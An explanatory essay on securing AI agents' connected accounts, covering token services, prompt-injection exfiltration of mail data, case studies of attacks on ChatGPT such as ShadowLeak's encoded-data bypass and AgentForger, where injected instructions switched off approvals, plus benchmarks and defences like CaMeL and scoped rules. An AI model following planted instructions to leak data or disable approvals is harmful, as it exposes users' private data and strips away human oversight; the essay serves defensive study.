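On average, the central service exposes a quarter as many connections. In most years it exposes none, but in a year with a break-in it exposes all of them. The averages would be equal if the service were as likely to be broken into as a single application, however many applications there are. A service therefore has to be harder to break into than its typical customer, preferably by some margin, because a break-in would harm so many people at once.

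It is hard to judge from outside whether a token service keeps customers and tools apart. A specialist company can spend more on security than 200 small developers can, and Chen and colleagues' study of leaking skills suggests that some developers are careless. But a store of 100,000 connections also attracts more capable attackers than a store of 500. The Drift and Klue thefts don't show whether a shared service is safer than separate integrations, because nobody knows how many smaller thefts would have happened if each customer had built its own.

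Central storage does make it easier to respond to a break-in. A service that discovers one can disable all its connections and ask the providers to revoke the tokens, as Klue began to do. If the tokens were spread across 200 applications, each developer would have to discover the theft and respond separately, and some never would. Even a fast response can't recover data that scripts have already copied.

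The damage can also spread beyond the exposed connections. The Drift thieves searched the Salesforce records for keys to other systems that the original tokens couldn't open. Mailboxes and shared files often contain passwords and keys too, so a thief who can only read Ana's mail may find a way into accounts she never connected to any agent.

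## What tool outputs disclose and what instructions they carry

When Ana asks her agent to summarize her mail, the access token can stay out of the model's context, but the messages have to enter it. The messages may include passwords, sign-in codes or instructions from a stranger.

### What a reply can contain

Tool replies often contain more than the task needs. To tell Ana when her rent is due, the agent needs one date from one message. But a search tool may return whole messages, including the quoted thread and every recipient's address, and a search for "landlord" may turn up letters about an old dispute. All of this goes to the company that hosts the model, and some of it may stay in the application's logs. Kim and colleagues list unintended tool outputs and logging among the ways agents leak personal data.

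The data a tool returns may include credentials. People keep API keys in documents and send each other passwords in chat. Mailboxes receive sign-in codes and password-reset links, because many services treat access to someone's mail as proof of identity. File services issue signed download links, which let anyone who has the URL fetch the file until the link expires. Like a bearer token, these credentials generally work for whoever holds them. The token service has no record of them, and disconnecting Ana's mailbox doesn't cancel them.

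A failed call can expose the credential that the token service was supposed to hide, because programs often print the request's address or headers when they report an error. FRED, the economic data service in Corvic's experiment, takes its key in the web address, so an error message that repeats the address would also reveal the key. If the application retrieves the token, its debugging output may include the `Authorization` header. If the token service proxies the call, it has to remove the header from any provider error message that echoes it. Agents usually read error messages to decide what to try next, so a secret in one is likely to reach the model.

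An outsider can also write part of the reply. Radware's *ZombieAgent* notes that any source ChatGPT can read through a connection, such as a shared folder or a code repository, can both supply private data and deliver an attacker's instructions. The attacker can hide the instructions from Ana in tiny or white letters, which the model receives as ordinary text.

An attacker may not need to give the agent any instructions. Kim and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from malicious data injection, in which an attacker plants false information, such as a value used in a payment. If Ana asks her agent to pay the landlord's latest invoice and the attacker has sent a convincing fake, the agent can pay the attacker while following only her instructions.

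### A reset link for an account Ana never connected

Suppose Ana's assistant has read-only access to her mailbox through `conn-82` and can also open web pages. Ana also has a project tracker account that she has never connected to any agent.

1. An attacker enters Ana's email address on the tracker's "forgot password" page, and the tracker emails her a reset link.
2. The attacker sends her an email with a hidden instruction.
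3. Ana asks the assistant to summarise today's unread mail.
4. The token service attaches `AT-1` to the request. The mail host returns both messages, and the application adds them to the context.
5. The model follows the hidden instruction and requests a page on the attacker's server, with the reset link copied into the address.
6. The attacker opens the reset link, chooses a new password and signs in to the tracker as Ana.

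Neither the model nor the attacker ever had the mail token. The tracker's log shows an ordinary password reset, and disconnecting the mailbox afterwards doesn't give Ana her account back.

The attack fails if the model ignores the instruction or if the reset link expires before Ana asks for a summary. An assistant that checks her mail on a schedule makes the timing easier for the attacker. The attack would also fail if the tracker required a code from Ana's phone, but not if it sent the code by email, because the agent could read that too.

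### How the data leaves

In step 5, a web request carried the data to the attacker's server. The requested page doesn't have to exist, because the server can record the address of every request it receives.

A rendered image works in a similar way, except that Ana's browser makes the request. Some chat applications display images from addresses in the model's answer, and the browser fetches them without a click. An ordinary link can carry the same data, but Ana has to click it.

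The agent can also use another connection to copy the data somewhere the attacker can read it, such as a public code repository or a shared document, or it can send him a message from Ana's account. Messages in her name can also spread the attack, because her colleagues have reason to trust them.

Whether Ana's employer can detect the leak depends on which computer makes the request. When her browser fetches an image, the employer's security software may log the request. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack in which the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the employer's software couldn't detect it.

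### Two connections that are unsafe together

To steal data by prompt injection, an attacker needs a way to get his text to the model, private data for the model to read, and a way to get that data out. Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for agents, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Two tools can each lack one part and supply all of it together:

| What the agent can do | Receives outsiders' text | Reads private data | Can send data out |
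|---|---|---|---|
| Read Ana's mail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open web pages | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row assumes that the application doesn't display images from outside addresses. A mailbox connection that can also send mail has all three parts by itself.

An administrator who reviews each tool separately could reasonably approve both of these. As with the confused deputy, each permission is legitimate on its own. Reviewing combinations takes much more work, since ten connectors form 45 pairs. The combined data can also reveal more than any single source. In one Zenity Labs test, an agent searched Google Drive, SharePoint and Outlook in a single run and sorted what it found for the attacker.

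The order in which an agent uses its tools also matters. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its long-term memory in a chat after it used a connection, but Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connection afterwards. A file the user shared with ChatGPT could plant a rule in that memory that made ChatGPT carry out the attacker's task before answering each later message, even in new chats.

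### Four attacks on ChatGPT's connected accounts

Security researchers have demonstrated this attack on real products several times. In Zenity Labs' 2025 *AgentFlayer*, the victim uploads a document to ChatGPT and asks for a summary. The document contains hidden instructions for ChatGPT to search the victim's connected Google Drive for API keys and include them in the address of an image. When the victim's browser fetches the image, it sends the keys to the attacker.

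OpenAI had anticipated this method, so ChatGPT checked image addresses before displaying them, and the check blocked the researchers' first attempt. But it accepted addresses at Microsoft's cloud storage service, where any customer can store an image and log the requests for it. The researchers obtained keys stored in the Drive this way, without needing the token that gave access to it. OpenAI and other vendors issued patches after Zenity's research, though Zenity Labs doesn't describe OpenAI's change.

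ShadowLeak, also from 2025, attacked ChatGPT's Deep Research agent while it had access to Gmail and the web. The victim only had to ask the agent to research that day's email. A hidden instruction in one message made the agent find an employee's name and home address in another message and send them to the researchers' server.

The agent refused the researchers' direct requests, and when they gave it a suspicious address, it searched for the address online instead of opening it. After several attempts, they got the model to encode the personal data first, so the software that made the request received only a meaningless string. This version worked every time in repeated tests.

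The flaw was that the browsing tool could send data to any address, without the kind of check that ChatGPT applied to images. The attack did not require the Gmail token, and Radware reports no exposure of it. Radware told OpenAI about the attack in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August.

OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from changing web addresses, so it could no longer add stolen data to them. Radware's ZombieAgent attack got around this by supplying many fixed addresses and having ChatGPT open them in an order that spelled out the data. A choice among 32 fixed addresses carries five bits of information, so enough requests can convey any text. OpenAI fixed this on 16 December 2025. *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, from Particle.news, reports that OpenAI restricted which links from emails the agent may open.

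In June 2026, Zenity Labs reported AgentForger, an attack on the page where companies build ChatGPT workspace agents. The page automatically carried out instructions in the link used to open it. One click by a signed-in employee created an agent that used the accounts the employee had already connected, so no provider showed a consent page. The instructions also turned off approval for sending mail through Outlook and scheduled the agent to run every five minutes.

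After that, the attacker controlled the agent by sending email to the employee. The agent read each message through the mail connection, followed its instructions and emailed the results back. According to Zenity Labs, the agent found a term sheet for an acquisition, employees' pay data and a password in a Slack message. It also sent colleagues a Teams message in the employee's name, with a link to a fake Microsoft login page.

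AgentForger involved two design flaws. The page acted on a link without asking the employee, and the same instructions could switch off the approvals meant to restrain the agent. The agent used existing connections, so the attacker didn't need the tokens for them, and Zenity Labs doesn't report obtaining any. OpenAI fixed the problem four days after the report.

These were demonstrations by companies that sell security products, and none of the disclosures describes a theft from a real customer. They all concern ChatGPT, but that doesn't show that other assistants are safer.

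### How often planted instructions succeed

Recent models resist planted instructions much better than earlier ones, but a failure rate means little without the details of the test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's July 2026 comparison of models on a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The figures give the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

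| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

TechFeed reports that the benchmark uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces. Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models almost never failed. Claude models did best on a test that Anthropic helped design, although the outside partners make the result more credible.

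With a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time:

`1 − (1 − 0.002)^15 ≈ 0.030`

The measured 2.0% is lower, which suggests that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others and that repeated attempts at the hard ones add little. A small rate can still matter if an attacker can write to many people. If the 0.2% rate held outside the test, an attacker who sent one email to each of 10,000 users' assistants would compromise about 20 of them.

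OpenAI published a much lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on 3 August 2026. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, instructions hidden in material the agent processed succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, two other versions of GPT-5.6. Direct attacks on Sol, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. These figures are averages over attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, so they can't be compared directly with the 20.0% in Anthropic's table.

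Attack success rates also depend on the attacker's skill. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections and tested it against GPT-5.1, an older model. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. A low success rate for known attacks may therefore rise against a more skilled attacker.

In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared safety documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It found that OpenAI's prompt injection test for GPT-5.5 covered connectors but used only known attacks. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in four settings, including tool use and browsing, and Google published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3.

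Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but this result applies to Anthropic's own browser software. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero failures in 129 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers also choose the attacks that work, so a random sample would understate the risk.

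### Returning less and removing secrets

There is reason to limit what the model receives even when the injection rate is low. A mail search can return only the sender, subject and date of each message, and a second tool can fetch the body of one message when the task needs it. The agent can then find the landlord's invoice without bringing the tracker's reset link into the context. This works less well for "summarise today's unread mail", because the agent has to read every body. Subject lines can also contain sign-in codes, which the search would still return.

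The token service or the application can remove secrets before the reply reaches the model. API keys from well-known services often have a recognizable format, which makes them fairly easy to find. Passwords and reset links have no common format, so a filter has to rely on the surrounding words, which is less reliable. If an assistant never needs to sign in anywhere, withholding password-reset messages and sign-in codes completely is safer, though Ana would then have to look them up herself.

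Logs also need filtering. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing authorization headers, cookies, secrets in web addresses and signed links, but keeping the connector identifier and the policy decision so that investigators can reconstruct a call. If the application filters only its logs, the model still receives the original error message.

Filtering out planted instructions is harder than filtering out keys. Software can remove invisible text from an email, which Radware recommends as one layer of defence, but an attacker can also write the instruction in visible text. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are models trained to recognise planted commands in the content an agent reads. They have to distinguish an attack from a colleague's ordinary request, and they would need other evidence to detect a fake invoice that contains no command.

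Limits on what an agent can request don't filter what a tool returns. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes constraints that a company can place on an agent's use of a connector. For example, a constraint can stop the agent from searching email for the word "confidential", but a permitted search can still return a message that contains the word.

### Tracking where data came from

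Another approach leaves the data in place and restricts what it can influence. Kenney and colleagues point to CaMeL, a system that works out a task's steps and data flow from the user's trusted request, then checks each tool call against rules about that data.

Suppose Ana writes "send the landlord's invoice to Marta". A system of this kind could handle it as follows:

1. It makes a plan from Ana's request alone: find the invoice, then send it to Marta.
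2. It searches the mailbox and labels the results as mailbox data, which outsiders may have written.
3. Before sending, it checks that the recipient came from Ana's request or her address book and that she asked to send this kind of data.

A sentence in the landlord's email can't add a step or change the recipient, even if a model would have followed it. Unlike a classifier, the system doesn't have to detect that the sentence is an attack.

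The approach works less well when Ana asks the agent to do what an email says, because the plan then has to come from the email. Also, if a model summarizes ten messages, the summary has to carry the restrictions from all ten messages' labels, because nobody can reliably tell which sentence came from which message. Strict rules would then block much useful work. Labels can show that a bank account number on an invoice came from the mailbox, but not that the number is false.

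### Restricting where data can go

Even if an injected instruction gets through, an application can keep the agent from sending data anywhere useful to an attacker by refusing to display images from outside addresses and letting the agent call only approved hosts. Kenney and colleagues add that redirects must not move credentials or sensitive results to another destination. The software therefore has to check the address again after every redirect.

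An approved list is unsafe if an attacker can use any entry on it. AgentFlayer used storage on a trusted host, and an attacker can use a shared document or public repository in the same way. The list should therefore name the particular storage account, document or repository that the agent may use. ZombieAgent shows that forbidding changes to an address isn't enough if the attacker can choose the addresses in advance.

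A stricter application could also remove web access once the agent has read private mail. The agent would do its public research first, or pass a narrow question to a second agent with no access to the mailbox. Someone still has to check that question, because it could contain the private data.

Blockchain.News describes an OpenAI safeguard called Safe Url, which looks for conversation data in an outgoing request and either blocks the request or shows the user what it would send. Seeing that data gives Ana better evidence than a general warning about an unfamiliar site. However, neither she nor a simple text comparison could easily recognise ShadowLeak's encoded string.

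Radware, which sells protection for agents, considers it more robust to monitor whether an agent's actions still match the user's original goal. This could catch a request unrelated to a mail summary, even if the destination is on the approved list. But the monitor has to infer the goal from Ana's words, and if it uses a model to do that, an attacker may be able to mislead that model too.

OpenAI's connector constraints can limit an agent's email to recipients at one domain. With such a rule on its mail connection, the agent in AgentForger could not have emailed its results to an outside attacker. The rule would not have stopped the Teams message, which went to the employee's colleagues.

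## How far scopes, policies and approvals can narrow a connection

A company that wants to limit whom its agent can email needs a rule like OpenAI's because the mail host's permissions seldom restrict recipients. A scope permits a kind of operation, such as reading or sending mail, but usually doesn't specify which messages, to whom, for what purpose or how many. When Ana asks her agent to send the landlord's invoice to Marta, she intends one message to one recipient, but the agent uses a connection that can read every message and write to anyone.

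### What Gmail, GitHub and Slack let an application request

None of the Gmail scopes Google lists can be limited to a particular sender, recipient, label or message. `gmail.readonly` gives read access to every message and the mailbox settings. `gmail.metadata` gives access to the headers and labels of all messages, but not their bodies. `gmail.send` allows sending to anyone. `gmail.compose` allows both writing drafts and sending mail, so an agent that should only prepare drafts for Ana can also send them. A few scopes work only while the user has a Gmail add-on open, so an overnight job can't use them.

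Google reviews applications that request `gmail.readonly` more strictly than those that request `gmail.send`, because it categorizes scopes by how much user data they expose. If an outsider is influencing an agent, permission to send mail may be more dangerous than permission to read it.

In the older of GitHub's two systems, OAuth apps, the `repo` scope gives full read and write access to code in public and private repositories, according to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* says that read-only access to source code is not available. An agent that only needs to answer questions about Ana's code can therefore also change code in every repository where she can.

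GitHub Apps, the newer system, allows much narrower access. The account owner chooses which repositories an app can access, and the app can request permission to use issues but not code, according to GitHub's comparison of the two systems. Each time the app requests an installation token, it can limit that token to particular permissions and up to 500 named repositories, but it can't exceed what the owner granted. A separate permission covers single files, such as `config.yml` in GitHub's sample records.

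However, the installation token represents the app, not Ana. GitHub checks only what the app may read, so the application has to check whether Ana may see the same repository. A GitHub App can instead use a token that lets it act on Ana's behalf, and GitHub then records that it did so.

At Slack, the channels a scope covers can depend on the type of token. With a user token, `channels:history` covers any public channel, according to Slack's *Tokens*. With a bot token, it covers only the public channels to which someone has added the app, according to Slack's *channels:history scope*. Ana's team can thus select a channel by adding the bot to it. Slack's *search:read.public scope* describes a broader search permission, which covers every public channel in the workspace, including those the user hasn't joined.

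Google Drive's scopes come closest to limiting an agent to the files a task needs. Google describes the `drive` scope as covering all of a user's files, and `drive.file` as covering only the files she uses with the application. For desktop and mobile apps, Google can show a file picker as part of the consent flow in the browser, so Ana selects the files when she agrees. But her agent then can't search the rest of her Drive for a lease she has misplaced.

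| Service | A broad permission | The smallest thing a user or owner can select |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | `gmail.readonly`: all messages and settings | The whole mailbox |
| GitHub, OAuth app | `repo`: read and write, all repositories the user can reach | All public repositories, with `public_repo` |
| GitHub App | Repository contents, read or write | One repository, or named files |
| Slack, bot token | `search:read.public`: all public channels | One channel, with `channels:history` |
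| Google Drive | `drive`: all files | One file, with `drive.file` |

### Twelve messages in a mailbox of 40,000

Suppose Ana asks her agent to add up last year's rent. The task needs 12 invoices, but the `gmail.readonly` scope lets the agent read all 40,000 messages in her mailbox.

Suppose also that 8,000 of the messages date from last year and that the landlord has sent 60 in total. Software outside the model could apply tighter limits than the scope does:

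| Limit | Messages the agent can open | Share of the mailbox | Can it finish the task? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| `gmail.readonly` | 40,000 | 100% | Yes |
| `gmail.metadata` | None, only their headers | 0% | No, the amounts are in the bodies |
| Only last year's messages | 8,000 | 20% | Yes |
| Only messages from the landlord | 60 | 0.15% | Yes |
| Any 20 messages | 20 | 0.05% | Yes, if it opens the right ones |

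The last limit allows the fewest messages, but the limit to the landlord's messages is safer, even though it allows three times as many. Under the last limit, an attacker who influences the agent can choose which 20 messages it opens, and he would choose the bank letters and password resets. The limit to the landlord's messages excludes those. It also keeps the attacker's own email away from the model, unless he can forge the landlord's address or break into the landlord's account.

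The excess also grows over time. If Ana receives 40 messages a day and keeps the connection for a year, her agent can read 14,600 messages that did not exist when she consented.

### Why connections collect more scope than they need

*OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) examined 62 apps from Google's marketplace for workplace software and found that 50 of them (81%) requested more access than their functions needed. One travel feature had to request access to the whole mailbox to read flight confirmations, because Gmail offers nothing narrower. The researchers judged each app's needs from its description, and they chose the apps for variety, so the 81% is not an estimate for all apps. The problem of coarse scopes predates agents and does not depend on a language model, but it affects agents too.

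Token services add to the excess access when several agents share one connector. In a forum post, *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send*, a developer using the automation platform n8n needed only to send mail and manage a calendar. Google's consent page also listed permission to read, modify and compose mail, as well as full access. The developer suspected that n8n's handling of Gmail credentials was the cause. In a milder case, the calendar integration service Cronofy asks every user for `drive.file`, which it needs to attach files to events. *Why do you need access to my Google Drive?* explains that making this scope optional would have required more than one application and more powerful scopes.

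Google's *Restricted scope verification* tells developers not to request full mailbox access for an app that only sends mail occasionally, and applications that store data from restricted scopes on a server must pass a security assessment. But reviewers assess the application as a whole rather than each task. If some agents on a shared connector read mail and others send it, the connector needs both scopes even though each agent needs only one.

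Reusing a connection has a similar effect within one agent. Ana consents once, and every later task uses the same record, so the connection needs the broadest access any of those tasks requires. Developers can't easily predict what access that will be. Ibrahim and Li point out that agents can produce actions nobody listed when defining the scopes, and that a token's contents stay fixed once the server issues it.

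A developer could request fewer permissions at first and ask Ana for more when a task needs them. But an overnight job would then stop until she woke up, and some users refuse the new request or never finish approving it. Providers also discourage frequent requests. GitHub, for example, allows an OAuth app ten new tokens an hour for the same user and scopes, and asks the user to confirm the permissions again if the app exceeds that. An agent that requested a new token for every small task could reach this limit quickly.

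### What users understand when they consent

People who are trying to get something done often pay little attention to permissions. In a 2012 study of Android phones, Felt, Ha and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions while installing an app, and only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Phone permissions have changed a lot since then, but a consent page that interrupts a task is likely to get little attention too.

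The breadth of a permission request affects whether people accept it. In a study by Li and colleagues, 100 online participants were 56% to 78% less likely to refuse a narrow request than the conventional one. At those rates, if 50 of 100 people refused access to a whole mailbox, between 11 and 22 would refuse the narrower request. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to request less access where the provider lets them.

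Even a user who reads the consent page carefully doesn't learn everything she needs from it. "Read your email" describes what the application can do, but Ana may understand that without realising that a stranger's message could direct the agent that reads it. The page often doesn't state the purpose of the access either. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021) found that context affects how people judge a permission. It recommended that providers automatically review and revoke both whole apps and individual permissions, which would help with connections that users have forgotten. According to Li and colleagues, most providers let an app keep its access unless it has gone six months without using it.

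### Requesting less from the provider

With incremental consent, an application requests one permission at first and another when a task needs it. The provider enforces the limit on permissions, so it holds even if someone steals the token. GitHub shows the user how a new request differs from the app's existing access and lets the user grant less than the app requested or reduce the access later. According to Slack's *search:read.private scope*, an AI application needs separate consent inside Slack's own app before it can search private channels, and the user can withdraw that consent.

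Incremental consent delays excess access but doesn't remove it. After a year of tasks, Ana's connection may have accumulated every scope that a less careful developer would have requested on the first day. Someone has to revoke the permissions she no longer needs, but the developer has little reason to give up access that might be useful later.

A standard called Rich Authorization Requests, or RFC 9396, lets an application describe what it wants in more detail than a scope can. The application sends a structured list, `authorization_details`, in which each entry has a type and fields that suit that type. For Ana's rent task, an entry might look like this, with field names invented for the example:

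`{"type": "mail", "actions": ["read"], "from": "landlord@example.com", "year": 2025}`

The provider would show Ana these limits on the consent page and enforce them on each call. This works especially well for payments, because the application knows the amount and the payee before it asks for permission. But an agent often doesn't know which messages it needs until it has searched for them, so the request has to describe a category, such as mail from one sender, and the provider has to be able to check which messages belong to it.

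Providers have to build all of this. Li and colleagues explain that a provider must change its interfaces without breaking existing apps and give developers long notice before withdrawing the old ones. The documentation for Gmail, GitHub and Slack describes scopes or the provider's own permission system, not this format. A provider can also add a narrower scope, as Google Calendar did with one that reveals only whether a person is free or busy. That is enough for scheduling a meeting, but Google first had to decide that the use was common enough to deserve a scope.

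Developers can separate reading from writing themselves by using a separate identity for each, as Kenney and colleagues recommend. For Gmail, one connection could hold `gmail.readonly` and another `gmail.send`. The provider enforces each token's scopes, and the application decides which connection a task may use. The agent that adds up Ana's rent gets only the read-only connection, so an injected instruction can't make it send mail. The separation doesn't help if an agent holds both connections in the same task. On GitHub, developers have to use a GitHub App, because an OAuth app can't get read-only access to private code.

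### Rules in the token service

When the provider's narrowest scope is still too broad, the token service can refuse calls that the token would allow. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the host, method, path, inputs, tenant, volume and user's rights in ordinary code outside the model. For a task that also sends Marta the total, the rules might be:

```
allow GET  /messages       if the search is limited to from:landlord@example.com
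allow GET  /messages/{id}  if that search returned this id
allow POST /messages/send  if marta@example.com is the only recipient
deny  everything else
```

Checking a call's method and path is not enough to enforce the second rule, because a message's ID doesn't show who sent it. The service has to keep a record of what the search returned. For the third rule, it has to read the recipients in the outgoing message, including Bcc recipients. The last line covers calls the rule writer didn't think of. A mail host may also have a command that sends a saved draft, or a setting that forwards incoming mail, and a list of forbidden calls that included only `/messages/send` would block neither.

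These rules work only for proxied calls, because an application that retrieves the token can bypass the service. Zandi and colleagues describe presets such as `code-review`, which request only the GitHub permissions that a type of task needs. The provider enforces these limits even after an application retrieves the token, but they can't be finer than the provider's own permissions.

Someone also has to write the rules, and each provider has its own paths, inputs and ways of naming a recipient. Vercel's service alone has more than 100 ready-made connectors. Ibrahim and Li consider it impractical to list every action an agent may take. They would instead limit the resources it can reach, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets, and reuse the permissions a company has already defined for its employees. The company's authorization system would check these limits at every request,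 along with conditions such as a time limit or the network the agent is on. This saves a lot of work for a company's own documents, but it helps less with an outside mail host, which has no record of which messages concern budgets.

Requests that each pass a check can also add up to more access than anyone intended. If the service allows 20 messages per task and the agent runs 50 tasks a day, it can read 1,000 messages a day and an entire mailbox of 40,000 in 40 days without breaking the rule. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified limits on accumulated access and enforcement at the moment of each call as the two main unsolved problems in authorizing agents. A daily limit would help, but an agent can also combine small amounts of data from several providers, and each provider's limit covers only its own data.

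### Filtering mail on the user's own device

Li and colleagues propose enforcing the limit on the user's phone or in her browser instead, with a system called OAuthHub. OAuthHub holds the broad connection to the provider, downloads the data, filters it and passes on only what the app has declared it needs. An app that organizes trips would get the flight confirmations but not the rest of the mailbox. The provider doesn't have to change anything.

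The design depends on when apps need data. Of the 62 apps, seven needed it only at installation, 36 when the user did something and 19 on a schedule. The device is on in the first two cases, and the researchers argue that most scheduled jobs can wait until it is on. In a wider search, fewer than 3% of apps needed access at times that a personal device could not support, for example to start an automatic build when a colleague changes shared code.

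In a test with 18 students acting as developers, programming tasks took an average of 9.1 minutes with OAuthHub and 18.0 with ordinary OAuth interfaces. The saving is encouraging, but the researchers built the system they were testing, and none of these figures measures how well it resists an attack. An agent is also a harder case than most of the apps. If Ana's laptop is closed, her overnight job has to wait until morning, and a filter written for flight confirmations won't help when she asks about her rent. The broad token is now stored on her own device, where a thief would find only one person's connections, but few people protect a laptop as well as a good company protects its servers.

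### Approving particular actions

An application can also ask Ana to approve certain calls before it makes them. Kenney and colleagues would require approval for transfers, deletion, publication outside the organization, changes to permissions, bulk exports, changes to live systems and expensive calls. The application or the token service enforces this by holding the call until she answers. Under this list, the application would need Ana's approval to export the mailbox but not to add up 12 invoices.

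Approval is useful only if Ana sees what will happen. Ordinary code should show her the recipient, text and attachments taken directly from the call. A summary written by the model is unreliable, because an injected instruction could make the model describe a bank letter as an invoice. If any of these details changes after she approves, the application has to ask again. The application must also prevent the agent from turning approvals off, which the agent did in AgentForger.

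The number of requests matters as much as their content. Suppose Ana's agent asks for approval 60 times a day and she needs 20 seconds to read each request properly, which adds up to 20 minutes a day. If one request a week is harmful, she has to find it among 420, after a long run of requests that were right to approve. She probably wouldn't read the last one as carefully as the first, and the Android study suggests that many people don't read even the first. Approvals therefore work best for actions that are rare and hard to undo. For common actions, an automatic rule is usually better, even if it is cruder, because it applies the same check every time.

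### Fixing the permitted data flows in advance

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which needs fewer decisions from Ana. It plans the task from her request before reading any untrusted data. One model writes the plan as a short program without seeing her mail. A second model reads the messages and extracts values from them, such as an amount or a date, but can't call any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that the application controls, runs the program and enforces the rules on where each value may go.

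An injected instruction can still change the values the second model returns. The connection keeps its broad scope, but the limit restricts how this task can use it.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with its security guarantees in place. An agent without the defence completed 84%. That seems a reasonable trade-off for an agent with access to someone's bank letters, though the figures come from one benchmark and from 2025 models. How well CaMeL works in daily use depends heavily on the rules. If they are too loose, they allow the leak, and if they are too strict, the application has to ask Ana about each blocked call, which brings back the problem of too many approvals.

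### What a rule cannot judge

Suppose Ana's agent can read and send mail, and she has asked it to answer the landlord's latest message. Four mistakes or attacks need four different measures:

| What the agent tries to do | What can stop it |
|---|---|
| Delete old messages | Scopes that cover only reading and sending |
| Send a bank letter to a stranger | A rule that limits recipients |
| Send the landlord a bank letter that Ana didn't mention | A rule on which data may go to whom |
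| Accept a 15% rent increase in its reply | A person who reads the reply |

In the last case, the reply goes to the right person, Ana asked for it, and it contains nothing private. The landlord's email was an ordinary request for more money, not an attack, and the model agreed to it. A rule could look for numbers or for words such as "accept", but it would also block replies that Ana wants to send, and it couldn't determine whether 15% is a bad deal in her city. A second model could review the reply, but it would have the same weaknesses as the first.

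The token service can at least make sure that Ana decides whether to send each reply. Gmail's scopes don't separate drafting from sending, but a rule for proxied calls can allow the agent to save drafts but block it from sending them. Ana then opens each draft in her own mail program and sends it. This takes her a minute per reply and means the agent can't answer mail overnight, and she can still press "send" without reading the draft.
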